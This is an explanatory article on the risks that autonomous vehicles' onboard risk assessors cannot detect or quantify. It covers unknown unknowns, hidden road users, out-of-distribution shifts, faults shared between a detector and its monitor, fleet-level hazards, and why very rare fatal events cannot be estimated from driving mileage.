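# Risks that autonomous systems cannot detect or quantify: unknown unknowns, rare events and out-of-distribution hazards

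## What does an onboard risk assessor compute, and what does it leave out?

A self-driving vehicle or mobile robot has to judge many times a second how dangerous its situation is. Its onboard risk assessor does this by turning sensor data into an online risk estimate, a number or warning level that rises as harm becomes more likely or more severe. When the estimate passes a set limit, the vehicle or robot slows down or switches to a fallback, such as stopping or calling a remote human.

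An onboard risk assessor estimates the risk from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, such as a hidden pedestrian or a flooded lane. It can assess only hazards that the system can sense, has a model of and has enough data on. Nuclear engineers, carmakers and machine-learning researchers have all studied the remaining hazards under their own, overlapping names (unknown unknowns, rare events, out-of-distribution hazards).

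### From sensing to acting

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a four-stage model of an autonomous system: sense, understand, decide and act. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect data about the surroundings. Perception software, usually a set of neural networks, turns the data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead and a parked van on the right. Planning software predicts how those objects will move and picks a course. Controllers then steer and brake to follow that course.

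The system estimates risk after it has interpreted the scene and before it decides what to do. The assessor therefore works only from the list of objects that perception produces, and a cyclist left off that list adds nothing to the estimate.

Developers also define in advance a system's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of places, weather, roads and speeds in which it is meant to work. A model has usually learned to handle only part of its ODD, so a car can be operating within the ODD and still meet things that its model handles badly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. Its ODD excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, which the model may never have learned if they appear in only a few training images. The model can also read some other sign poorly because the settings that gave the best overall score in training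 happened to work badly for that sign.

### The formula and its missing term

The usual definition of risk comes from nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage. An onboard assessor boils such a list down to one number:

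$$\hat{R}(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(h_i\mid o)\,S_i$$

Here $o$ is the current observations, $h_i$ is the $i$-th hazard on the list and $S_i$ is its severity. The hazards must not overlap, or the same crash counts twice. Kaplan and Garrick objected to this shortcut because multiplying probability by damage can give a rare catastrophe the same score as a frequent scrape. But a planner that has to rank many possible paths in a fraction of a second needs a single number.

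A current version shows what goes into each term. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as the expected severity of a collision with another road user:

$$R=\int_{B}s(\theta,v_e,v_o)\,p(z)\,dz$$

The integral runs over the set $B$ of all positions, headings and speeds of the other road user that would mean a collision. The density $p(z)$ describes how likely each of them is, given noisy measurements. The severity $s$ depends on the relative heading $\theta$ and the two parties' speeds, $v_e$ and $v_o$. In the worked version, the uncertainties follow bell curves, and severity is calculated from kinetic energy, with a weight for which parts of the vehicles hit each other. At the moment of contact in simulated tests, a head-on collision scored 2.0 × 10⁵ and a rear-end collision 1.5 × 10⁵. The method covers each vehicle's outline with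 slightly oversized circles so that it never underestimates the collision probability, and it runs fast enough for real-time planning.

That guarantee concerns the shape of a road user the car has already perceived. Other recent formulas also depend on the car having perceived the road user. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) multiplies collision probability by estimated harm for each pair of road users and takes the highest value along the planned path. A road user the car hasn't perceived can't be paired with it, so the formula leaves out the risk of hitting them.

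The true risk has a second part:

$$R(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(h_i\mid o)\,S_i+\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{list}}P(h_j\mid o)\,S_j$$

In a hypothetical example, a car is driving along a country road after a week of rain. Its risk assessor lists three hazards for the next kilometre and scores the severity of each from 0 to 100.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car crosses the centre line | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 |
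| Cyclist swerves | 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 0.004 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 |
| **Online risk estimate** | | | **0.010** |
| Road collapses over a washed-out culvert (not on the list) | 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 0.090 |
| **True risk** | | | **0.100** |

Suppose the car slows down when its estimate of the risk reaches 0.05. If the estimate is 0.01 and the true risk is 0.1, the car keeps its speed even though the risk is twice the limit. In a dry summer, the chance of a collapse might be only 1 in 10 million, and the estimate would be accurate to within 0.1 per cent. Thousands of summer trips without a collapse would therefore give nobody a reason to doubt it.

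The complaint that risk assessments omit scenarios predates self-driving cars. Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, argued that no list of scenarios deserves trust, because any list is finite and the possibilities are infinite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that every list is incomplete. They rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because a risk analysis of any alternative would be just as incomplete. They proposed adding one category to a list of N scenarios, number N+1, for everything that nobody has thought of. Analysts can estimate its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, using the fact that no such scenario has occurred in all the years of operation so far.

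That is sensible in a safety report for a power plant, but it helps much less in a moving car. The extra category adds the same amount to the estimated risk on a sound road as over a hollow culvert, so it can justify driving more slowly everywhere but can't warn of the danger at the culvert. To make the added amount rise there, somebody would have to work out which observations go with the danger, and by then the hazard would be on the list.

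### Where the list comes from: a parking system

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes the development of a safety assessor for automated valet parking, from the first hazard analysis to the running software. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off point, and it parks itself. An emergency brake engages when a neural network detects an obstacle within a critical distance. The car must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

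The designers first drew a graph of the system's abilities and marked what each depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on the weather, the light and the angle of the sun. They then traced the events that lead to and follow from one hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object. They arranged these events in a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into causes joined by "and" and "or", and gave each basic event measurable conditions with bounds. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst of five grades of fog starts when visibility falls below 60 metres.

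Next they turned the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow is a dependence. Each event became a node, and each "and" or "or" became a table of conditional probabilities. Experts filled in the tables at first, and simulation data can later correct them. Other nodes represent how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how thoroughly the developers tested the neural network, and how much its output varies when parts of it are switched off at random (a technique called Monte Carlo dropout).

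The car starts to move only after this. It feeds the current weather, light, road type and speed into the network as evidence, and the network returns an updated probability. This is a degree of confidence in the safety claims made for the obstacle detector, not the probability of a collision, so it can supplement a formula like that of Tolksdorf and colleagues but not replace it. The system ran in the driving simulator CARLA while a script changed the weather. The paper gives no figures on how closely the confidence followed the detector's real mistakes.

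The assessor uses only environmental inputs identified in the analysis done beforehand. The weather node covers rain, fog and snow, but not smoke. If a car burns in the garage and fills it with smoke, the evidence is still dry weather, lamps on and low speed, all of which support high confidence. Only the dropout node might react, and whether it does depends on how the detector behaves on smoky images, which can't be determined from a fault tree.

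### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of shift

Engineers commonly distinguish two sorts of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains under a given model, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out in the next second. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as data come in. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car that has just started and has only a rough value for its wheel diameter, and so for its speed, until measurements narrow it down. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) uses a car whose mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. Probability theory can account for both sorts in a risk estimate, but only in the first sum, the one over listed hazards.

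In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023), who work at the car supplier Bosch, therefore add a third kind, ontological uncertainty, which is complete ignorance of something relevant. Their example is a universe with two planets, whose orbits can be estimated more accurately the longer they are observed. A third planet then pulls both off course, and no refinement of the model's numbers could have corrected the error. Gansch and Adee hold that nobody can ever rule out such ignorance on open roads. They also think that safeguards built into the car, such as redundant sensors or networks that report their own uncertainty, can hardly deal with it, and that monitoring cars in the field and updating them works better. They base this judgement on their classification, not on tests, but it conflicts with much of the hope placed in onboard warnings.

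In machine learning, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different probability distribution than the training data. Here, $x$ is the input, such as a camera image, and $y$ is its correct label.

- Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. A network trained on daytime images drives at night: a pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the pixels are different.
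- Under semantic shift, the labels change. Electric scooters arrive in a city where the training images showed only cars, bicycles and people on foot, and the network has no class for them.
- Under concept shift, which Hodge and colleagues count as a form of semantic shift, $p(x)$ stays the same and $p(y\mid x)$ changes. A city opens its bus lanes to all traffic, and the same paint on the road now means something else.

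Night-time makes a probability in the first sum inaccurate, and the scooter may have no term in that sum. An input can also be unusual without being dangerous. For example, an empty road under a strange red sky is far from the training data but harms nobody.

### Unknown to whom?

Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox, because he didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and that "absolute" risk is always somebody else's estimate. In this sense, the "true risk" in the formula above is the estimate of an observer with a longer list, such as a road engineer who has inspected the culvert.

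Madala and Do (2021) point out in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* that there are at least three observers to consider with a self-driving car. A hazard is "unknown" to software that has no model or data for it, or that fails to use what it has.

Gaps can occur in a learned model, in the vehicle as a whole, or in what its engineers anticipated. The learned model has the narrowest scope. A network trained to read traffic signs cannot recognize pedestrians, which does no harm if another network in the same car detects them. The vehicle as a whole may be unable to handle snow if it was developed for a region where snow almost never falls. It can also fail to use information it has, as when its lidar registers a pedestrian, its cameras do not, and the software gives priority to the cameras. Madala and Do call this an unknown known. Finally, the engineers may never have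 imagined a pedestrian in a reflective costume.

An unknown unknown is a hazard that a given observer has no model of, without knowing that the model is missing. With a known unknown, the observer has noticed the gap, as when a runtime monitor (a component that watches another one during operation) flags an image as too uncertain to trust. The three observers do not have to agree on which category a hazard belongs to. Madala and Do say at one point that whatever the engineers have never heard of is also unknown to the car, but then allow that a network can generalise and get such a case right. The second statement is safer, because a network may well brake for an animal that nobody in the company has ever seen.

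### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the car industry's standard for harm done by a car in which nothing is broken. It covers incomplete specifications and sensors or algorithms that perform too poorly, while another standard covers faults in the electronics. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
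|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

Development is meant to move scenarios towards Area 1. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) tried out the standard's 2019 forerunner for the American road-safety agency NHTSA. In one scenario, drawn from the categories of a fatal-crash database, lane markings are missing and a lane-centring system may follow the car in front, whose driver may be swerving. Identifying this hazard moves the scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. It reaches Area 1 if the designers make the system check the leading car's path against landmarks and show that the check works. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that Area 3 is unlikely ever to be emptied, and whatever remains there adds to the system's residual risk.

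"Known" in this scheme mostly means known to the engineers. They may have classified a scenario as Area 2 while the car's risk calculation still has no term for it.

### Missing a hazard and misjudging one

A risk assessor can also miscalculate the risk from a hazard that is on its list and that it has detected. *Watch out for the risky actors* (Jha, Miao and colleagues, 2021) measures risk by the share of a car's safe paths that other road users take away. In the paper's simulated test with seven vehicles, the software received the exact position of every car, so it could not overlook any. One car changed lane and later braked hard. The software predicted motion in straight lines, and its prediction error for that car jumped both times. On a real road, the software could not have measured this error, because the car's future positions would not yet be known. It could only have approximated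 the error from the spread of its own predictions.

A failure of detection removes a term from the formula, while a failure of quantification leaves the term in place with a wrong probability or severity. On a flooded lane, detection can fail because the water lies beyond a crest and leaves no trace in the sensor data, or because the detector classifies visible water as wet asphalt. Quantification fails if the software recognises the flood but estimates its depth at five centimetres when it is fifty. A rule to stop at any water of unmeasured depth would save the car only in this last case, because the software must recognise the water for the rule to apply.

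## Which hazards can no onboard assessor detect from its own data?

An onboard risk assessor cannot detect a hazard that leaves its observations unchanged. It computes its online risk estimate from those observations, meaning the current sensor data and whatever it has stored from earlier, so two situations that produce the same observations get the same estimate, however different their danger. For example, a car's sensors receive nothing from water beyond a crest. If the road up to the crest looks the same with and without the water, no software, including a better flood detector, can slow the car down only when there is water.

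### The best possible assessor

There is an exact answer to how well an assessor can do with a given set of observations. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, separate two records of the same run. The path, $\pi$, contains everything relevant about the system and its surroundings, such as the true position of every vehicle. The trace, $\tau$, contains only what the sensors report. The risk $r(\pi)$ is the probability that the system will break a safety rule, such as a minimum distance, within a set number of further time steps. An assessor receives the trace and has to approximate $r(\pi)$. Skurka and colleagues call the assessor with the smallest mean squared error the ideal monitor:

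$$M^*(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(\pi)\mid\tau\,\right]=\sum_{\pi}P(\pi\mid\tau)\,r(\pi)$$

Skurka and colleagues point out that even an ideal monitor's risk estimate can be wrong, because the observations do not fully determine what is happening. The ideal monitor averages the risks of all paths that could have produced the trace, weighting each by its probability given the trace. In the paper's running example, an autonomous plane approaches a runway that ground vehicles are crossing, and the monitor receives the vehicles' perceived positions rather than their true ones.

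The misjudgement can be large. Suppose that one parked van in 10,000 hides a child who is about to step out, and that the car's sensors detect no sign of the child. A car that drives on will hit the child, so the true risk is 1 at that van and 0 at the other 9,999. The ideal monitor assigns a risk of 1 in 10,000 to every van, which on average exactly matches the collision rate but doesn't identify the dangerous van. Because every van gets the same estimate, a car that relies on it will either slow down for all of them, 9,999 times without need, or slow down for none and hit the child.

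The best possible assessor and one that ignores hidden children altogether get almost the same average score. Over the 10,000 vans, an assessor that always returns zero has a total squared error of 1, and the ideal monitor has a total squared error of 0.9999.

More information helps only if it makes the observations differ. A map and a clock would let the assessor sort the vans into groups. The chance that somebody is standing behind a van is perhaps 1 in 500 outside a school when lessons end and 1 in a million in a motorway lay-by. Within each group, the assessor still cannot tell one van from another. A shoe visible beneath the van is far more useful, because it appears only where somebody is standing.

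A cleverer decision rule doesn't get round the problem either. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove this for any component that approves or rejects planned actions while a system is running. Take a harmless van, a van with a child behind it, and the action of driving past at full speed, which is safe only at the harmless van. Three quantities matter:

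- $\beta$ is the probability that the check rejects the action at the harmless van.
- $\alpha$ is the probability that the check approves an unsafe action at the van with the child.
- $\delta$ measures how far the sensor data at the two vans differ. It is the largest gap in probability that any event in the data can show between them, from 0 for identical data to 1 for data that never overlap.

The theorem states that

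$$\alpha+\beta+\delta\geq 1$$

The proof starts with the harmless van, where the check approves the action with probability $1-\beta$. The data at the other van differ by at most $\delta$, so the check approves the action there with probability at least $1-\beta-\delta$. Every approval there is unsafe, so $\alpha \ge 1-\beta-\delta$.

If the two vans produce identical data, a check that lets the car pass 95 per cent of harmless vans also lets it pass 95 per cent of the vans with a child. If an occasional glimpse of a shoe raises $\delta$ to 0.1, the check still lets the car pass at least 85 per cent of the vans with a child. The car cannot tell the two vans apart from identical data, but Wan and colleagues stress that safe operation may still be possible. The designers may be able to show in advance that the dangerous state cannot occur, for instance because a fence keeps children off the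 road. Or the car can choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as creeping past every van.

### Hidden road users and slippery roads

The most familiar class of undetectable hazard is one the sensors can't reach, such as a child behind a van. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a collection of drone recordings of junctions with traffic lights, calls it visual shielding when a road user comes out from behind a vehicle or obstacle into a car's path. To find these cases in the recordings, a search procedure draws a sector of view in front of a car, looks for a road user in the sector who is hidden by another, and checks that the hidden one is approaching and will cross the car's path. The procedure works because the drone recorded the hidden road user from above. The car lacks this information, but a roadside camera or a radio signal from the other vehicle could also supply it.

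A car can still estimate how often somebody is in a place that it can't observe. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) simulates the same drive many times from a given position and speed. The simulated car follows its normal controller while no pedestrian is in sight and brakes hard as soon as one appears. The share of runs without a collision is the estimated probability of safety. This estimate can help the car choose a speed, but it also depends on how many pedestrians the designers put into the simulation and where. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) describes a left turn in which another vehicle hides the approaching traffic. The car, using a learned map of risk, began to slow down before the hidden vehicle came into view.

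Both methods treat the blind spot as a known unknown. The car registers an area it can't observe and adds the same amount of risk whether or not the area is empty. *DRIFT* (2026) makes the dependence on observations explicit by starting every point in its map of driving risk at zero and adding risk only from observable evidence, such as nearby vehicles, conflicting lanes or a blind spot. Risk builds up in a blind spot as it grows and drains away when the view clears. Starting at zero keeps arbitrary guesses out of the map, but it also means that a hazard with no observable sign, such as the hollow culvert under a sound-looking road, adds no risk.

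A car can't easily measure road friction while it drives straight at a steady speed. The tyres need very little grip then, so the wheel sensors report almost the same values on black ice as on dry asphalt. The difference appears once the car brakes or turns. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) calls a system diagnosable if an observer can eventually infer every fault from the system's output. In one of Bollig's toy systems, the output after a fault is always identical to the output without one, so no observer can ever diagnose the fault. In another, a symptom always follows the fault, but there is no limit on how many steps it can take to appear. Black ice resembles the second system, and its first symptom may be a skid.

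The car can test for ice before the symptom appears by braking briefly on an empty stretch. The wheels respond differently on ice, so the two roads no longer produce the same data. Wan and colleagues' theorem allows for such tests, including series in which each result determines the next test. They show that, for sensors with a linear response and normally distributed noise, the upper limit on $\delta$ grows with the square root of the number of measurements. The limit stays at zero if no available measurement responds to the difference.

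A car can detect low friction by testing for it, but a road weather station or a report from a car that has already slipped would reveal it sooner. A child behind a van is undetectable in principle from the car's own data as long as no sensor picks up any trace of the child. Better software can't solve this, but a sensor with a different line of sight can detect the child.

### Hazards that the model has no category for

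A self-driving car may fail to register a sofa that has fallen off a lorry, even when the sofa is in full view of the camera. Object detectors in these cars learn to recognise a fixed list of classes, such as vehicles and pedestrians, and sofas are not on the list. The camera image still differs from that of a safe road, and a remote human who looked at it would recognise the danger at once.

*UNCOVER* (2024) addresses this gap by adding one class to a detector for everything not on the list. It makes the training objects more varied by mixing in images from other fields. It then uses a depth map, which gives the distance to each point in the image, to discard false alarms, especially at close range. The method runs in real time and finds a high share of the unknown objects in driving benchmarks, which shows that this kind of hazard can be detected in principle.

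Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, divide the weaknesses of neural networks by origin into nurture and nature. Nurture covers biased or insufficient training data and poor labels, which developers can often fix. Nature covers weaknesses that are harder to remove because they belong to the networks themselves, such as a lack of causal reasoning. One attack they consider is a sticker that, when placed on a vehicle, makes a network classify the scene as an empty road. They rate the risk from unseen objects as high because such objects, although rare, can lead to a fatal crash.

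The weakness with the sofa comes from training, and somebody can add sofas to the training images, but only after thinking of sofas. The weakness with the sticker is closer to an inherent one. The camera records the hazard in both cases, so neither weakness is an impossibility of the kind that Wan and colleagues prove.

A model can also lack a whole variable. Skurka and colleagues tested this with monitors trained on simulated runs. Their monitors use a hidden Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. The observer receives only signals that depend on the state. To be cautious, they gave each probability a range and had the monitor report the highest risk that the ranges allow. With enough samples, such a monitor provably approaches the ideal one if the learner receives all the state variables that matter.

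In some tests, Skurka and colleagues withheld some of these variables. In one such test, a game of snakes and ladders used as a sanity check, the monitor underestimated the risk of some runs, although it was designed to err on the high side. At some alarm thresholds it missed more dangerous runs than the ideal monitor did. In the other small and medium-sized tests it missed fewer than the ideal monitor at every threshold, even where variables were missing. Caution about the probabilities in a model protects against errors in those probabilities, but it does not reliably protect against a variable that the model leaves out. Someone who knows the system has to add that variable.

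### Ordinary readings from a changed system

A system can change while every reading stays within its usual range. Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023), in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, describe a blocked cartridge in an automated insulin pump. The pump's log shows normal deliveries, but the insulin doesn't reach the body. The wearer notices high blood sugar and takes a correction dose. When the blockage clears, the insulin arrives all at once, and blood sugar can fall dangerously low.

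Maity and colleagues tried to detect faults from changes in the relation between insulin and blood sugar. They fitted equations for the two to recent data and compared the coefficients with those from fault-free operation. In an established simulator, their deviation score normally ranged from about −0.02 to 0.04. Five runs with a blocked cartridge scored between 0.35 and 0.43. Four more, in which the wearer also reported an uneaten meal to get extra insulin, scored between 0.27 and 0.53. With the blockage alone, blood sugar stayed above the safety limit, so an alarm for low blood sugar alone would not have sounded. The test was small, with nine runs of one kind of fault in one simulator, but the faulty runs scored well above the normal range.

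Two of the researchers, Banerjee and Gupta, later extended the idea in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (2026), a study for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They define unknown unknowns as scenarios that are absent from development and testing and that come from a change in the system's dynamics without a shift in the data's distribution. They built eight benchmarks in which the training data contain ordinary anomalies, which do shift the distribution, but no unknown unknowns, while the test data contain both.

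They also looked into why existing anomaly detectors for sensor data had scored so well in earlier work, and found two practices that inflate the results:

- Point adjustment uses the correct answers to turn missed anomalies into detected ones after the fact. If a detector flags one moment of a long anomaly, the evaluator counts the whole stretch as found, even if the alarm came near its end.
- Threshold leakage means that the evaluator sets the alarm threshold with the help of the test data and their labels, which nobody has when a real system is running.

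With both practices, even simple untrained procedures matched or beat trained detectors. Without them, the existing detectors did much worse on the eight benchmarks. Banerjee and Gupta's method, SPIE-AD, recovers the equations behind the signals from successive stretches of data and raises an alarm when those equations depart from the ones for normal operation. Without either practice, it beat the other methods on all eight benchmarks and on six further datasets.

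An unofficial summary of the study, PaperNotes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, reports scores from 0 to 100 that combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. On the simulated insulin-cartridge fault, SPIE-AD scored 91.5 and the best other method 13.8. The lead was much smaller on real records of blocked insulin tubes, where the scores were 70.0 and 57.9. According to the summary, six of the eight benchmarks are simulations of drones, an aircraft and insulin delivery, the other two use real medical data, and none involves a road vehicle.

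The study's definition of unknown unknowns is narrower than the usual one and in one respect the opposite of it. *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning*, by Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, defines them as data points outside the known distribution, which Banerjee and Gupta exclude. Both kinds qualify in the broader sense, which concerns only gaps in an observer's knowledge. A detector that does well on one kind may therefore be useless for the other, even if both papers describe their target in the same words.

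The fault must still cause some shift in the data, because SPIE-AD could not detect it if the signals behaved exactly the same before and after. Each signal keeps the same spread of values, but the way the signals move together changes, and many detectors miss this change. Such faults are therefore detectable in principle, though hard for present methods.

The problem is worse when the change affects how the readings relate to something the system does not measure. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) includes two such cases. In one, a model was trained to predict the remaining life of jet engines with a compressor fault, then tested on engines that could also have a fan fault. In the other, a cheap carbon monoxide sensor on an Italian street was calibrated on data from before December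 and used through the winter, while the cold and its own ageing changed its response. For each input, at most 1.6 per cent of the winter data lay outside the earlier range.

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods that give each prediction a range meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. Across their seven hardest tests, including the engine and winter-air tests, the ranges from 11 of the methods contained the true value only 40 to 75 per cent of the time on average. The twelfth method can decline to answer when an input is too unlike the data it was calibrated on. It declined 98 per cent of the time in the five tests with inputs beyond the training range. This safeguard helps little in the engine and winter-air tests, because their inputs resemble the calibration data.

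Such a change can only be found by measuring the outcome. On the Italian street, a certified analyser next to the low-cost sensor recorded the correct values. The sensor's own readings could not have shown that their relation to those values had changed, so this kind of hazard is undetectable in principle until outcomes are measured. The same is true when a city opens its bus lanes to all traffic.

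### Faults that the monitor shares

Engineers often add a second safeguard to catch the failures of the first, for example a runtime monitor that checks a pedestrian detector. Suppose that each of the two fails once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same case once in a million:

$$0.001\times 0.001=0.000001$$

Now suppose that the monitor fails in 30 per cent of the cases in which the detector fails. Then both fail together in 300 cases out of a million, which is 300 times as often:

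$$P(\text{both fail})=P(\text{detector fails})\times P(\text{monitor fails}\mid\text{detector fails})=0.001\times 0.3=0.0003$$

This is a common-cause failure if one cause, such as road salt on a camera that both safeguards use, disables both at once. The 30 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows why such failures are easy to overlook. In a million cases, the monitor still fails only 1,000 times, 300 of them together with the detector, so a test of the monitor alone gives the same result as before. The connection appears only if somebody tests the monitor and detector on the same cases and knows the correct answers.

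Improving the monitor may not help either. If its developers removed all 700 failures that it does not share with the other safeguard, its failure rate would fall by 70 per cent, but the two safeguards would still fail together 300 times in a million.

Hodge and colleagues list several faults that arise in the vehicle before any data reach a learned model, such as a camera that produces blurred images, a loose mounting that makes a sensor vibrate, and a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. A monitor that receives blurred images might detect the fault because they look different from sharp ones, but a unit error can produce readings that look normal. For example, 28 degrees Fahrenheit is below freezing, but a module that reads the number as Celsius reports a warm summer's day. If the ice warning and its monitor both rely on this module, neither will react.

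Faults that interrupt a signal are the easiest to find. In another of Bollig's toy systems, a fault shows up as one time step without the usual output, and an observer who counts the steps can infer the fault from the gap. A sensor that freezes and keeps repeating its last value leaves no such gap.

Two safeguards can also share a fault without sharing a sensor. If the people who labelled the training images did not label wheelchair users, and both the detector and the monitor learned from those images, both may treat a wheelchair user as background. A monitor trained on different labels could catch the error, because the wheelchair user is visible in the image. But no analysis of a plausible but false temperature reading can expose the error without other data, such as a second thermometer or a weather report. Whether a shared fault is detectable therefore depends on what the designers allowed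 the safeguards to have in common.

### Dangers that show only across a fleet

Some hazards affect every car's data too weakly for any one car to detect them. Suppose a software update doubles a fleet's crash rate from one to two per million kilometres. A car that covers 20,000 kilometres a year for 15 years would expect 0.3 crashes at the old rate and 0.6 at the new one. Most cars would have no crash in either case, so they could not detect the change from their own records. Ten thousand such cars together would have about 17 crashes a month at the old rate and 33 at the new one. The operator could notice this difference, which is four standard deviations, within weeks.

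Small perception errors can add up in the same way. Madala and Do mention a traffic-sign detector that reads a sign correctly in one frame and misses it in the next, for reasons its engineers may not know. In one car's data, these misses look like noise. But if the logs of 500 cars show that they missed the same sign at the same hour of the morning, an engineer can visit the site and may find that the low sun shines straight into the camera.

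Other dangers arise from what the cars do together. If 200 cars take the same side street to avoid a traffic jam, each one detects an ordinary queue, but together they block the way for an ambulance. A control centre that receives all their positions can detect the blockage as it forms.

A better model inside one car would not reveal these hazards, because the missing information is in the other cars. Pooling the cars' data can reveal them, but only to the extent that the cars have recorded signs of them. If a child behind a van steps back at the last moment and no sensor picks up any sign of it, the near miss does not appear in any car's log, however many cars the operator has.

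## How rare must a hazard be before its probability cannot be estimated?

An onboard risk assessor needs a probability for each hazard on its list. One way to estimate it is to divide the number of times the hazard has occurred by the miles driven. For a hazard that has never occurred, this estimate is zero whether the true rate is one in a billion miles or one in a trillion. As a rough guide, driving records can't reliably distinguish a hazard from an impossible event unless the hazard would occur, on average, about three or more times in all the miles on record.

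### The rule of three

The figure of three comes from a short calculation, which Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, sets out. Suppose that a hazard has the same small probability $\theta$ of occurring in every trial, such as a mile of driving, and that the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without the hazard is $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $\theta$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

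$$(1-\theta)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-\theta)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$. For small $\theta$, $\ln(1-\theta)$ is almost exactly $-\theta$, so

$$\theta\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot makes 1,000 left turns without a collision, its engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the collision rate is below 3 in 1,000. They have no evidence that the rate is close to that limit, and it could be as low as one in a million.

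The limit is looser when it must hold for many hazards at once. With $k$ kinds of hazard, the usual correction replaces 3 with $\ln(k/0.05)$, which is 7.6 for 100 kinds and 14.5 for 100,000. Engineers can't use this correction for unknown unknowns because they don't know $k$. Painsky derived a limit that doesn't depend on $k$. For 1,000 trials, it is about 7.8 in 1,000 for every kind of event that did not occur.

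### How many miles a fatal crash requires

Americans died on the roads in 2013 at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that their rate is no higher. The rule of three gives the answer:

$$n\approx\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

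Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years for this.

If a car lasts for 300,000 kilometres, or about 186,000 miles, the test would take nearly 1,500 car lifetimes. A person doesn't drive far enough in a lifetime either. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, estimates a lifetime of driving at 850,000 miles, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

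Large fleets now provide much more driving data than was available in 2016. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and Sina Auto's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026) reported in late October that the total had passed 300 million. Waymo says its fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week.

| Distance driven without a death | Miles | Highest death rate that fits, per 100 million miles | Multiple of the human rate |
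|---|---|---|---|
| One car's lifetime | 186,000 | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| One person's lifetime of driving | 850,000 | 350 | 320 |
| One week of Waymo's fleet | 4 million | 75 | 70 |
| Kalra and Paddock's test | 275 million | 1.09 | 1 |

In Kalra and Paddock's test, 300 million miles is enough only if nobody dies and the same system drives every mile. Each death raises the requirement. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), who used a slightly higher human death rate as their benchmark, put the total at 403 million miles with one fatal mishap and 535 million with two.

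The second condition is harder to meet. Koopman (2025) pointed out in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update may invalidate the experience gathered before it, and that updates may come weekly. Every change in the surroundings may do the same. The human death rate is also hard to estimate because it varies so much with circumstances. If only the miles since the last update count, a week of driving can rule out only death rates of about 70 times the human rate or higher. Counting only those miles is probably too strict, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged, but nobody has a rule for how much of the earlier mileage to include.

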